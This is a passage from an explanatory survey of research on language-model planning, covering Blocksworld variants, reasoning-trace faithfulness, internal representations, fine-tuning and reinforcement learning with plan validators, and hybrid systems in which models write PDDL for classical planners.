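| unstack b4 b2 | DETACH_NODE(n4, n2) |
| stack b4 b3 | ATTACH_NODE(n4, n3) |
| pick-up b2 | DETACH_FROM_ROOT(n2) |
| stack b2 b1 | ATTACH_NODE(n2, n1) |

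Gemini did about as well on the graphs as on the blocks. It solved 14 of the 48 High Towers problems, 13 of the 43 Harvest problems and 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge problems. One of its shortest plans had 1,284 actions, more than any valid plan it wrote for the blocks. But it failed on some easy graphs whose block versions it had solved, including the one with the 22-action plan.

So Gemini did not need words such as "stack" and "table". Still, "root", "leaf" and "child" are standard terms in programming, and the rule that only a leaf can be detached makes it fairly clear what to do. Gemini may also have recognized that the nodes stood for blocks. In the paper's printed answer to the 22-action problem, nodes n2 and n49 from the prompt appear as b2 and b49. Either the researchers changed the names before checking the plan, or Gemini had translated the nodes back into blocks.

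### What 47 tokens per action could mean

Google reports how many reasoning tokens Gemini uses for each answer. When Gemini succeeded, the number grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per action. At that rate, a 22-action plan would take about 1,000 tokens. The longest plan that Gemini got right in the block version of the Grand Challenge had 536 actions, which would take about 25,000 tokens. Failed attempts tended to use more tokens than successful ones.

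Bohnet and colleagues take the steady rate as evidence of simulation, in which Gemini works through the problem one step at a time and spends a fixed amount of text on each. But a model that drafts its plan in the trace and then copies it out also spends a fixed amount of text per action, whether or not it works out which facts hold. In a footnote, Bohnet and colleagues distinguish simulation, which tracks facts such as whether a block is clear, from "scripting", which produces a fixed sequence such as unstacking everything. They consider simulation more likely but cannot rule out a repetitive pattern.

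They also hypothesise that Gemini forms a kind of internal map of the towers, which lets it find a block without following every link. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such maps in models that had memorised a graph during training, whereas Gemini reads a new problem in its prompt. Testing the idea would require access to Gemini's internal activations.

The traces seem to support simulation. For the 22-action problem, Gemini started from the fact that b34 is on b3, listed the seven blocks to clear, did the same for b16 and then wrote out the actions. But Google does not publish Gemini's reasoning tokens, so the researchers could read only summaries, which may leave out detours or make the reasoning look tidier than it was. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) also points out that commercial models typically show users a summary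 instead of the tokens that training shaped.

### Correct plans after meaningless traces

Even a complete trace may not reveal how a model reached its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the search algorithm A\* solving it, and the resulting path. The log records every square that A\* adds to its list of candidates and every square it finishes exploring. A program can replay such a log and detect any illegal entry, which it can't do with a trace in ordinary English.

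After training on 500,000 examples, the models wrote a log and then a path for each new maze. Most correct paths came after a valid log, but some came after an invalid one. These made up 2.3% of the correct paths for a model trained on mazes without loops and 18.9% for a model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. In a separate test with harder mazes, the share rose to almost half.

The researchers then trained new models on mazes paired with logs from other mazes, so each log had the right format but was unrelated to its maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in new mazes of the kind it was trained on.

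| Training examples | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths with the correct logs | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Paths with logs from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained only on logs from other mazes never produced a valid log before a correct path, yet they did at least as well as the others. Writing a log evidently helped even when it contained nothing useful to a reader. As the share of logs from other mazes grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered, so the logs may have helped mainly because they were consistent in form.

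Commercial reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the model trained on random walls and correct logs went through it too, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that a model can give correct answers after a meaningless trace, but they do not prove that Gemini's traces are meaningless. The researchers used maze models that were tiny by current standards, trained them only on mazes, and made them imitate irrelevant logs. A larger pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, gave broadly similar results after the same kinds of training, but that setup was also artificial. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that a trace need not have a meaning that people can read.

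The maze models also bear on the figure of 47 tokens per action. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, compared the length of these models' logs with that of the log A\* would produce for the same maze. The lengths matched only loosely, and mainly on mazes similar to those in training. In *Beyond Semantics*, the rank correlation was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind. When the researchers removed the walls, which makes the task trivial, a model solved only five of 100 cases and often wrote until it ran out of space. The length of a trace can reflect how familiar a problem is. Blocksworld is among the most familiar planning problems, so Gemini's steady rate there may not carry over to other domains.

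*State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as a store for intermediate results. A model starts afresh with each token it produces, so anything it has worked out must reach the next step through the text. The tokens can carry these results even if their role in the computation differs from their meaning in English, so a trace can help a model plan without accurately describing how it does so.

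In some systems the written state clearly matters, because the next decision depends on it. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied agents that keep a written description of their surroundings and read it before each action. The tasks were moving objects, crossing rooms and calling software tools, and did not use PDDL. In 71 to 78% of failed runs near the point where the tasks became too hard, the description had become badly wrong before the first impossible action, typically two steps earlier. At least with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, impossible actions mostly came from a mistaken picture of the situation.

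### How the encoding of a renamed action changes

With open models, researchers can study what happens inside the model as well as the text it writes. Inside a model, every token has an encoding, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* tracks the encodings of action names while the open reasoning model QwQ-32B solves four-block puzzles. The study used 300 puzzles in 15 renamed versions. Picking up a block is called "attack" in one version, as in the usual Mystery Blocksworld, and "illuminate" in another.

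At regular points in the traces, they averaged the encodings of each action name over its recent mentions. They then subtracted the mean of all four actions, so that only what distinguishes one action from the others remained:

*r̃*ₐ = *r*ₐ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄) / 4

QwQ's encodings of "attack" and "illuminate", which both stand for picking up a block, became more alike as it reasoned, as we would expect if QwQ works out what an action does. The similarity rose until about 7,000 tokens into the trace and then levelled off, at roughly the point where QwQ stopped examining single actions and began to combine them. Encodings of different actions moved apart. The encodings shifted in the same direction in ordinary Blocksworld, so the change is not only a response to unfamiliar names.

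To find out whether the new encodings help QwQ solve puzzles, the researchers inserted them early in the trace, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever an action or predicate was mentioned, they mixed its current encoding *h* with a refined encoding *v* from successful traces:

*h*′ = ⅔ *h* + ⅓ *v*

They then rescaled the result to the original magnitude. The refined encoding came either from the same renamed version or from an average over all versions. Averaging should keep the action's role but remove the meaning of the word. As a control, they inserted random numbers. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 14 renamed versions, in percentage points.

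| Encoding inserted | At layer 20 | At layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same version | +1.57 | +0.57 |
| Average over all versions | +1.79 | +1.43 |
| Random numbers | −0.36 | – |

The largest gain for any single version was 11 points, in Mystery Blocksworld with its usual words, where QwQ had solved 33% of the puzzles. This was the best result from four layers, so it partly reflects luck. The average gains are small, though all eight that the researchers tested were positive. Three were statistically significant, but none would remain so after correcting for multiple tests.

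Other controls gave mixed results. When the researchers completely replaced the encodings with averaged ones, QwQ did better if each action received its own average than if the averages were shuffled among the actions. Subtracting the refined encodings lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. But in a smaller trial, inserting shuffled encodings from about layer 30 onward helped about as much as inserting the right ones, which the researchers cannot fully explain. In the earliest layers, even inserting random numbers raised accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings of the words.

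Those meanings strongly affected accuracy. QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles, but between 5% and 48% in the renamed versions that used real words. Among these, it did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", or "open" and "close", and best when they were unrelated mystical words. With random strings it reached 65%, because it recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the names, which took only about 2,000 tokens. The usual Mystery Blocksworld is neither the easiest nor the hardest renamed version, and a model's score on one version is a poor guide to its score on another.

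When the researchers fed QwQ's traces to its base model, which had no reasoning training, the encodings converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. The base model could therefore already give familiar words new meanings in context. Reasoning training led the model to write thousands of tokens about the puzzle, which gives the encodings time to change. This would explain why models that answer at once do so badly on renamed problems. The result also means that the content of QwQ's traces has some effect on its internal state, although the maze experiments alone might suggest otherwise.

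### Two abilities behind the answers

Planning needs more than knowing what each action does. To look for the separate abilities it requires, Huang and colleagues analysed which of the 1,040 open-ended questions in ACPBench Hard each model answered correctly. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each answered directly or after a reasoning trace, and most also worked as agents that could keep notes in files.

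The analysis uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests. In its simplest form, a model has an ability θ, a question has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

With two abilities that a question requires together, the probabilities multiply:

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) · σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Under the two-ability formula, a model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly only 18% of the time. Even a 100% chance on the first part would raise that to only 20%. A version in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other fitted the answers less well. The two-ability formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, slightly better than the 84.7% for a single-ability formula. A four-ability formula reached 86.3%, but the researchers preferred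 the simpler two-ability one.

Questions about the next state, the first impossible action in a plan and the actions possible now depend mainly on the first ability, which amounts to following local action rules. Questions about landmarks and about facts or actions that can never occur depend mainly on the second, surveying what is reachable. Finding the actions possible now also draws on the second ability, probably because a model has to list them all.

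The next table shows how the two abilities changed with the model's size and the way it answered. Positive numbers mean greater ability. The last two rows are relative to answering directly.

| | Following local action rules | Surveying what is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit of the logarithm of model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| With a reasoning trace | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| As an agent with notes in files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

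Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but not the second. This may be partly because some questions were too hard for every model. On the quarter of questions that most require the second ability, Qwen3.5-27B answered only 1% correctly as an agent, so differences would be hard to detect.

### What a model encodes but does not use

A wrong answer may mean that a model lacks the information it needs or has it but doesn't use it. To tell these apart, Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and predicts whether a proposed answer is valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the Qwen models' own judgements of the same answers were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

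The probe did best on questions about the next state, at 88%, and much worse on landmarks and unreachable actions, at about 58%. So the models often encode the right answer about local rules without giving it, but they seem to lack much of the information about reachability as well. The average gap between 66% and 50% may overstate how much the models fail to use, since models in the same study answered 63 to 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, depending on the skill. The way the researchers asked the questions probably affected the answers.

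*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) reports similar evidence from a model trained specifically to write plans. Probes could tell valid from invalid actions in versions of Gemma 2 9B that did not reliably give the valid ones a higher probability. The probes could also recover some, but not all, facts about the current state. In both studies, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose an action.

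Huang and colleagues also tried to compensate for weakness in the second ability. In one variant, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of everything reachable. In another, they had it write a program to produce such a list, and in a third, they gave it notes on its earlier failures. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Method | Reachable facts | Landmarks | Reachable actions |
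|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | 56.9 | 53.8 | 6.9 |
| Program written by the model | 35.4 | 22.3 | 7.7 |
| Complete, correct list in the prompt | 70.0 | 52.3 | 10.0 |
| Notes on earlier failures | 63.1 | 65.4 | 7.7 |

The list helped with reachable facts. An incomplete list lowered the score to 36.9%, a false one also lowered it, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the improvement came from the list's content. The model's own programs rarely produced a correct list, mostly because they described the problem wrongly. When one did, the model always answered correctly.

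This explanation fits the other two kinds of question less well, because the complete list did not help with landmarks and barely helped with reachable actions. Notes on earlier failures helped with landmarks more than any list did, so the second ability is less fixed than the comparison of model sizes suggests. The division into two abilities may also come partly from the benchmark, which was designed with eight separate kinds of question. Huang and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but not the leading commercial models, in which the second ability may have improved.

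## Does teaching a model with example plans carry over to new problems?

Most of the models described so far had no special training in planning. Researchers can also teach a model to plan by putting solved examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen material. They can then test what it has learned on new problems. A model taught with problems of three to five blocks might solve others of that size using only familiar patterns. Solving problems with 20 blocks requires a procedure that works at any size, and solving problems in an unseen domain such as Logistics requires working from rules the model has not practised.

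### Worked procedures in the prompt

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether a prompt can teach a model a procedure. Its simplest problems start with every block on the table and ask for a single tower. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. The worked examples in the prompt had towers of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to 20 blocks. The table shows the share of 261 such problems that each model solved.

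| What the prompt added to the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| An instruction to think step by step | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples listing the facts before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of clearing all blocks to the table, then building | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

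In tests by Stechly and colleagues, the prompt with a procedure for all Blocksworld problems did almost as well as the narrowest prompt with both versions of GPT-4, and better with Claude 3 Opus. These results don't support their conclusion that only the narrowest prompt kept most of the improvement.

The effect of tower height is stronger evidence for their view that the models had not learned a procedure. With every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, although a taller tower only requires repeating the same step more times.

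Small errors that accumulate over many steps could also produce this decline, so the researchers tested for them in an easier task, simplifying nested arithmetic expressions. GPT-4 Turbo solved all 118 possible single steps correctly but still failed on long expressions, and the researchers infer that accumulated errors were not the cause. But a step is harder inside a long expression, where the model also has to find the right part and copy the rest, so the test does not rule out errors in finding and copying. In one task the examples did carry over to much longer problems. GPT-4 Turbo could track whether a coin was heads up through 30 steps with at least 90% accuracy, but this requires keeping track of only one fact.

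In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Bohnet, Nova and colleagues gave models many solved problems without explaining the procedure. On problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% with one example and 48% with 40, and further examples did not help. GPT-4 Turbo rose from near 0% with one example to 43% with 200. For hard problems, easy examples worked better than hard ones, which would be surprising if the models had only copied the most similar plan. Bohnet and colleagues present their results as evidence against the pessimism of *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, but even the best Blocksworld scores were below 50%.

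Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems without any example.

### Learning to imitate a planner

Fine-tuning on plans gave high scores much earlier. In *Plansformer*, Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeT5, a model trained on program code, for each of four domains. They trained each copy on 14,400 problems with optimal plans from Fast Downward and tested it on 3,600 others. About 90% of the Blocksworld plans were valid, and 88% of those were as short as possible. In Towers of Hanoi, 97% were valid.

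These scores measure, at most, transfer to problems of the same size, because the researchers randomly split a set of very small problems into training and test sets. The Blocksworld problems had two to five blocks. If every goal fixes the position of every block, as in the example Pallagani and colleagues print, at most 3,917 of the 18,000 problems are distinct once block names are ignored. Most test problems therefore probably had a copy in the training data with only the blocks renamed.

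Scores after fine-tuning also fell as problems grew. Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S, a smaller model than those they had prompted, on optimal plans. It solved 96% of problems with 3 to 7 blocks and 67% of those with 8 to 20. In Logistics, it solved almost all problems with one or two packages and 63% of those with three to five.

### Ten practised domains and two new ones

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) directly tests transfer to unseen domains. The researchers generated 40,000 problems, 4,000 in each of ten domains from the 2023 planning competition. The classical planner Probe solved them, and VAL checked its plans. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 80% of these examples and kept the rest to monitor training. The model learned to write the plan from the PDDL domain and problem.

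After three passes through the training data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems in the ten domains. It solved none of the 250 problems from each of two domains left out of the fine-tuning, Rover and Briefcase.

The failed plans followed PDDL syntax, gave actions the right kinds of objects and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped back to earlier states or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Some knowledge of how actions work had therefore carried over, but the model lacked a way to choose which legal actions would lead to the goal.

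Belcamino and colleagues trained three more versions of the model to find out what it had learned in the practised domains. The table shows the share of 100 new problems per domain that each version solved.

| Domain | Standard | Renamed | Compact format | Compact format with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Floortile | 100% | 93% | 73% | 80% |
| Blocksworld | 90% | 100% | 4% | 92% |
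| Childsnack | 91% | 90% | 95% | 88% |
| Spanner | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Satellite | 16% | 13% | 16% | 34% |
| Maintenance | 98% | 0% | 99% | 98% |
| Parking | 56% | 45% | 62% | 14% |
| Transport | 84% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Miconic | 95% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| **Average** | 82.9% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 78.1% |

Unlike the tests that change only the prompt, the renamed version also used meaningless names in training. Each problem had its own set of names, such as "a_0" for an action and "o_7" for an object, and the share of renamed problems rose gradually from none to all. This kept the model from learning a fixed meaning for each name, so using the rules would have helped it more. It still solved no problems in the two unseen domains. It may have recognised the domains it trained on by their structure.

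For the compact format, the researchers removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from the plans, so a line like "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2)" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2". A program restored the missing parts before VAL checked the plan. The actions were the same, but the Blocksworld score was 4% instead of 90%.

Belcamino and colleagues infer that the model depends heavily on surface form, but the averages make this dependence look more general than it was. Of the 115 percentage points lost to renaming across the ten domains, 98 were lost in Maintenance, and the whole loss in the compact format came from Blocksworld and Floortile. Even without a change of format, the standard model's Blocksworld score was unstable, at 96% after one pass, 50% after two and 90% after three. Each version was trained only once, so chance may have contributed to the 4%. The failure in both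 unseen domains is more convincing because it occurred in all four versions.

### Rewards from a validator

A model that imitates plans learns to reproduce one planner's choice of actions, even where another plan would work. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model write several plans of its own, which VAL checks. Training then makes the plans with higher rewards more likely. The table shows the rewards that Belcamino and colleagues chose, applied to the four-block problem.

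| Plan | VAL's result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All six actions | Valid | +1.0 |
| Stops after "stack b4 b3" | Every action is possible, but the goal is unmet | +0.1 |
| Leaves out "put-down b1" | An action is impossible | −0.1 |
| Malformed text | VAL cannot read the plan | 0 |

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reward with the average for the same problem. If the model wrote the first three plans in the table, the average reward would be about 0.33. The valid plan would score 0.67 above it, and the other two would score 0.23 and 0.43 below. Oddly, the scheme gives malformed text a higher reward than a well-formed plan with one impossible action.

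Reinforcement learning here compares the rewards of different plans for the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all the rewards are equal. An untrained model almost never writes a valid plan, so the researchers started with a model that had trained for one pass on the compact plans and solved 51.9% of the test problems. Half a pass of reinforcement learning raised this to 80.1%, compared with 75.2% for the standard model after two full passes of imitation.

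Reinforcement learning took fewer passes but no less computing, because each pass took about five times as long and used two graphics processors instead of one. The gains were uneven. The model solved 92% of the problems in Blocksworld but only 14% in Parking, and still none in Rover and Briefcase. The Blocksworld result shows that the compact format does not itself prevent good plans. Rewarding any valid plan had removed the incentive to copy Probe, but the model was trained only on the same ten domains.

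### Training on checked steps

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained models to write out the state before and after every action. In the first phase, the model learned from explanations of why given plans were valid or invalid. In the second, it wrote its own plans with all the intermediate states, and VAL's verdicts guided further training for up to 15 rounds. One part of the training penalty counts the facts that the predicted state *S* and the correct state *S*′ do not share:

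*d*(*S*, *S*′) = |*S* \ *S*′| + |*S*′ \ *S*|

If the model writes that the hand is still empty after "unstack b1 b4" and leaves out that b4 is now clear, *d* is 2. The model received no feedback during testing. The table shows how many of the 100 problems in each domain Llama 3 8B solved.

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Explanations only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
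| Checked steps only | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Both, VAL reports only whether steps are valid | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both, VAL also explains the errors | 94 | 64 | 79 |

Detailed feedback helped most in Mystery Blocksworld. The gains are large, but it is unclear whether they show transfer to new domains or only to new problems. Verma and colleagues say their method carries over to other domains and call the test domains unseen, but they never list the training domains. All their sample prompts use Blocksworld. The 79% score in Logistics would be remarkable if the model trained only on Blocksworld. If it trained on all three domains, the scores only show that it could solve new problems in domains it had practised.

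The training material also contains at least one error. In a printed explanation of a faulty plan, the suggested correction stacks block a on block b and then picks up b, which is impossible with a on top of it.

### Training on failed attempts

Finished plans never show a solver abandoning a bad choice. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds failed attempts to the training data. A model explores different continuations of a partial solution, a validator marks the failures, and the model learns to respond to a failure with an instruction to return to an earlier step. During testing, a surrounding program carries out the instruction by deleting the abandoned steps from the text.

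In one Blocksworld experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on 3,035 problems with plans of at most 16 actions, then tested on 2,740 problems with plans of up to 42. The model trained only on successful plans solved 29.4%, and the model also trained on failures solved 50.4%. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 13 percentage points, but the detailed results show 21. Both models did worse as plans grew longer, although the one also trained on failures stayed ahead, so the training carried over only partly to larger problems.

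Backtracking itself explains little of the improvement. About a quarter of the test problems were solved only by the model with the fuller training, and it backtracked in just over 11% of those successes. The exploration had also added new successful continuations to the training data, which may have mattered more.

Recovery was much more important in a second task, in which the model moves through a graph but sees only the connections from its current position. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 3.8% of these problems after training on successful paths and 76.5% after training that included failures. Unlike in Blocksworld, a solver in this task cannot avoid wrong turns by reading the problem carefully. Beresnev and colleagues did not test either model on an unseen planning domain.

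### Does PDDL practice help with other reasoning?

Planning practice could also improve reasoning outside PDDL. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) explored this in *ProtoReasoning* with a model of 150 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. They hypothesized that problems in different fields share abstract patterns of reasoning, which a model can learn from formal languages. They added 2,424 planning tasks in PDDL and 4,196 logic problems in the programming language Prolog to 100,000 general training examples. In the PDDL tasks, the model had to write a plan, fill in missing actions or put shuffled actions in order. DeepSeek R1 supplied the reasoning traces.

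| Test | Without added problems | With added problems |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, company's own test | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| Logic puzzles (Enigmata-Eval) | 37.3% | 42.0% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 72.0% | 73.0% |

The gain in mathematics is too small to mean much. The other gains are larger, but we cannot tell whether PDDL practice caused them, because the model was trained on PDDL and Prolog problems together. He et al. also tested Prolog alone. Training on 453 puzzles written in Prolog raised accuracy on the same puzzles in English from 35.2% to 54.2%, nearly as much as training on the English versions (58.1%). Without R1's reasoning traces, Prolog training raised accuracy to only 41.9%, so much of the benefit depended on the traces. The same may be true of the planning tasks, but testing this would require an experiment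 with PDDL alone.

### From small trained models to large general ones

Qwen3-1.7B scored 0% in unseen domains, but some language models do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about a third of its Rovers problems, even with random names and no Rovers example in the prompt. Nobody outside Google knows how much practice in Rovers, or in planning generally, its training included. With a small model, researchers at least know exactly which plans they added. Even then, "unseen" means only that a domain was missing from the fine-tuning. Qwen still failed even though its original training text may well have included Rovers, which has been public for years.

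Differences other than size could also explain the gap. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on ten domains, which may be too few to make a general method more useful than ten domain-specific ones. It also learned to write its plans directly, without a reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning did not change this format. The models that failed Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task had also learned to answer without a reasoning trace.

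The small models are good evidence that training a model to imitate finished plans in a few domains can produce high scores there without teaching it to plan in others. We can infer little from them about models that learn to reason at length across many kinds of problems. A more informative experiment would train two versions of a model on the same domains, one with reasoning traces and one without, gradually add domains, and test each version on domains left out of training.

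## What happens when the model writes the specification and a solver finds the plan?

Solving a planning problem involves describing it precisely, finding a plan, and checking the plan. Hybrid systems divide these jobs between a language model and ordinary programs. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What the model writes | What other programs do | Guarantee | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
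| Formaliser with a planner | The problem in PDDL | Find a plan | The plan is valid for the PDDL the model wrote | The PDDL may describe a different problem |
| Proposer with checkers | Candidate plans | Reject invalid plans | Every accepted plan satisfies the checkers | The model may never propose a valid plan |
| Program generation | A heuristic or solution procedure for a whole domain | Run it on each problem | With a heuristic, plans are valid; with a procedure, none until a validator checks the plan | Slow search, or a procedure that fails on some problems |
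| Agent system | PDDL, plans or single actions, revised after feedback | Return plans, states and error messages | Depends on the tools | A revision may remove an error message but leave the wrong meaning |

The score of a hybrid system belongs to the whole combination, so it can be high even if the model plans badly.

### Translating a description for a planner

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as a formaliser, a model that translates descriptions into PDDL for a classical planner to solve. A human expert writes the domain file once. For each new problem, GPT-4 receives an English description and one example description with its PDDL problem file. GPT-4 writes the new problem file, the planner Fast Downward looks for a plan, and GPT-4 translates any plan it finds into English.

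The experiment covered 20 problems in each of seven domains, with a search limit of 200 seconds. The table shows the share of problems for which each method found a valid plan. GPT-4 on its own also had a worked example in its prompt.

| Domain | Task | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Mix cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
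| Grippers | Carry objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storage | Move crates into a depot | 25% | 85% |
| Termes | Build structures while climbing on them | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld | Replace flat tyres | 15% | 90% |

LLM+P solved 97 of the 140 problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 24. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out the facts that connect neighbouring tiles, so no plan existed.

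Without the example translation, LLM+P solved none of the problems. In one printed attempt, GPT-4 named the predicate for an empty hand "empty" instead of "arm-empty" and omitted the fact that block b1 was on the table. The omission is a real mistake, but GPT-4 had to guess the predicate's name because the printed prompt does not include the domain file.

A planner can also find a better plan than the model does. In a demonstration, a home robot had to take a mustard bottle from a coffee table to the pantry and throw away a soup can on a side table. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, for a plan cost of 31. In the planner's solution, the robot carried the bottle to the side table, put it down to throw the can away, and then took the bottle to the pantry, for a plan cost of 22.

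These results show that GPT-4 could usually extract the objects, initial facts and goal from a short description. They do not show whether it could choose actions or track their effects, because Fast Downward did both. They also do not show whether GPT-4 could write the rules of the domain, which was not tested.

### Well-formed PDDL for the wrong problem

The missing facts in Floortile at least caused a visible failure, but other mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose a model translates the four-block problem, in which b2 must end up on b1 and b4 on b3.

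| Mistake in the problem file | Result |
|---|---|
| A closing bracket is missing | The planner cannot read the file |
| "(handempty)" is missing from the initial state | The planner reads the file, but no action is possible |
| The goal contains "(on b1 b2)" instead of "(on b2 b1)" | The planner returns a six-action plan that puts b1 on b2 |

The plan for the reversed goal starts with the same four actions as the correct plan. VAL accepts this plan when checking it against the model's own problem file, and would reject it only when using a correct one. A user who has only the English description has no correct file to check against.

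*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for detecting such mistakes. It pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files, from Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile. Some descriptions list every fact, and others summarise, for instance by asking for each stack to be inverted.

Different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text would not work. If the goal is a tower of all four blocks with b1 at the bottom, adding "(ontable b1)" changes nothing, since b1 cannot be anywhere else. But adding "(ontable b3)" to the goal of the four-block problem does change it, because b3 could otherwise stand on b2. Planetarium's program therefore adds to each goal all the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then turns both files into graphs of objects and facts and tests whether the graphs match.

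A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. A test that checked only whether a planner could solve the problem in the file would have overstated GPT-4o's accuracy almost fourfold. The best model after fine-tuning, Gemma 2 27B, reached only 34.2%.

GPT-4o probably understood more of the descriptions than 24.8% suggests. Zuo and colleagues found that models often gave the objects types, although the Blocksworld and Gripper domains in the prompt had none. When the researchers ignored this mistake, accuracy rose considerably. Many published PDDL files declare types, so the models seem to have followed familiar files instead of the domain in the prompt, as we would expect from the retrieval argument. The benchmark is also stricter than some users need. It counts a file with the extra goal "(ontable b3)" as wrong,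 although every plan for that file also solves the original problem.

Newer models write PDDL that is almost always readable, but the content still has many errors. Tantakoun and colleagues had nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, write domain files for about 100 domains. The models could correct each file up to three times after a PDDL parser reported an error. The table shows averages across the models. The last two columns show how closely the preconditions and effects match those in a reference file, where 100 is a perfect match.

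| How the model writes the domain | Readable at first | Readable after corrections | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| One part of an action at a time | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6 | 70.0 |

Preconditions were harder for models to write correctly than effects, probably because descriptions tend to state what an action does and leave its requirements implicit. If a model omits the requirement that the hand be empty for "unstack", the planner may produce a plan in which a robot lifts b4 while still holding b1, and every step will be legal under the faulty domain file. More rounds of correction don't solve this, since Tantakoun and colleagues found that repeated corrections lowered the overall quality of the PDDL.

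### Proposing plans for outside checkers

Kambhampati and colleagues consider translation too limited a role for a language model, because it makes little use of the model's broad knowledge and restricts the system to problems that the planner's language can express. In their 2024 LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a complete plan, and checkers called critics examine it. Some critics test correctness, as VAL does, and others judge style. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until all the correctness critics accept a plan.

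Experts prepare the description that the critics use, once per domain, and users fill in missing details, once per problem. Nobody guides the model between attempts, because a person who knows the answer might give it away.

The critics guarantee that every accepted plan is valid according to their description of the domain, but the system relies on the model to find one. With VAL as critic, GPT-4 reached 70% in Logistics and did well in ordinary Blocksworld. It rarely produced a valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld, so the guarantee was of little use there.

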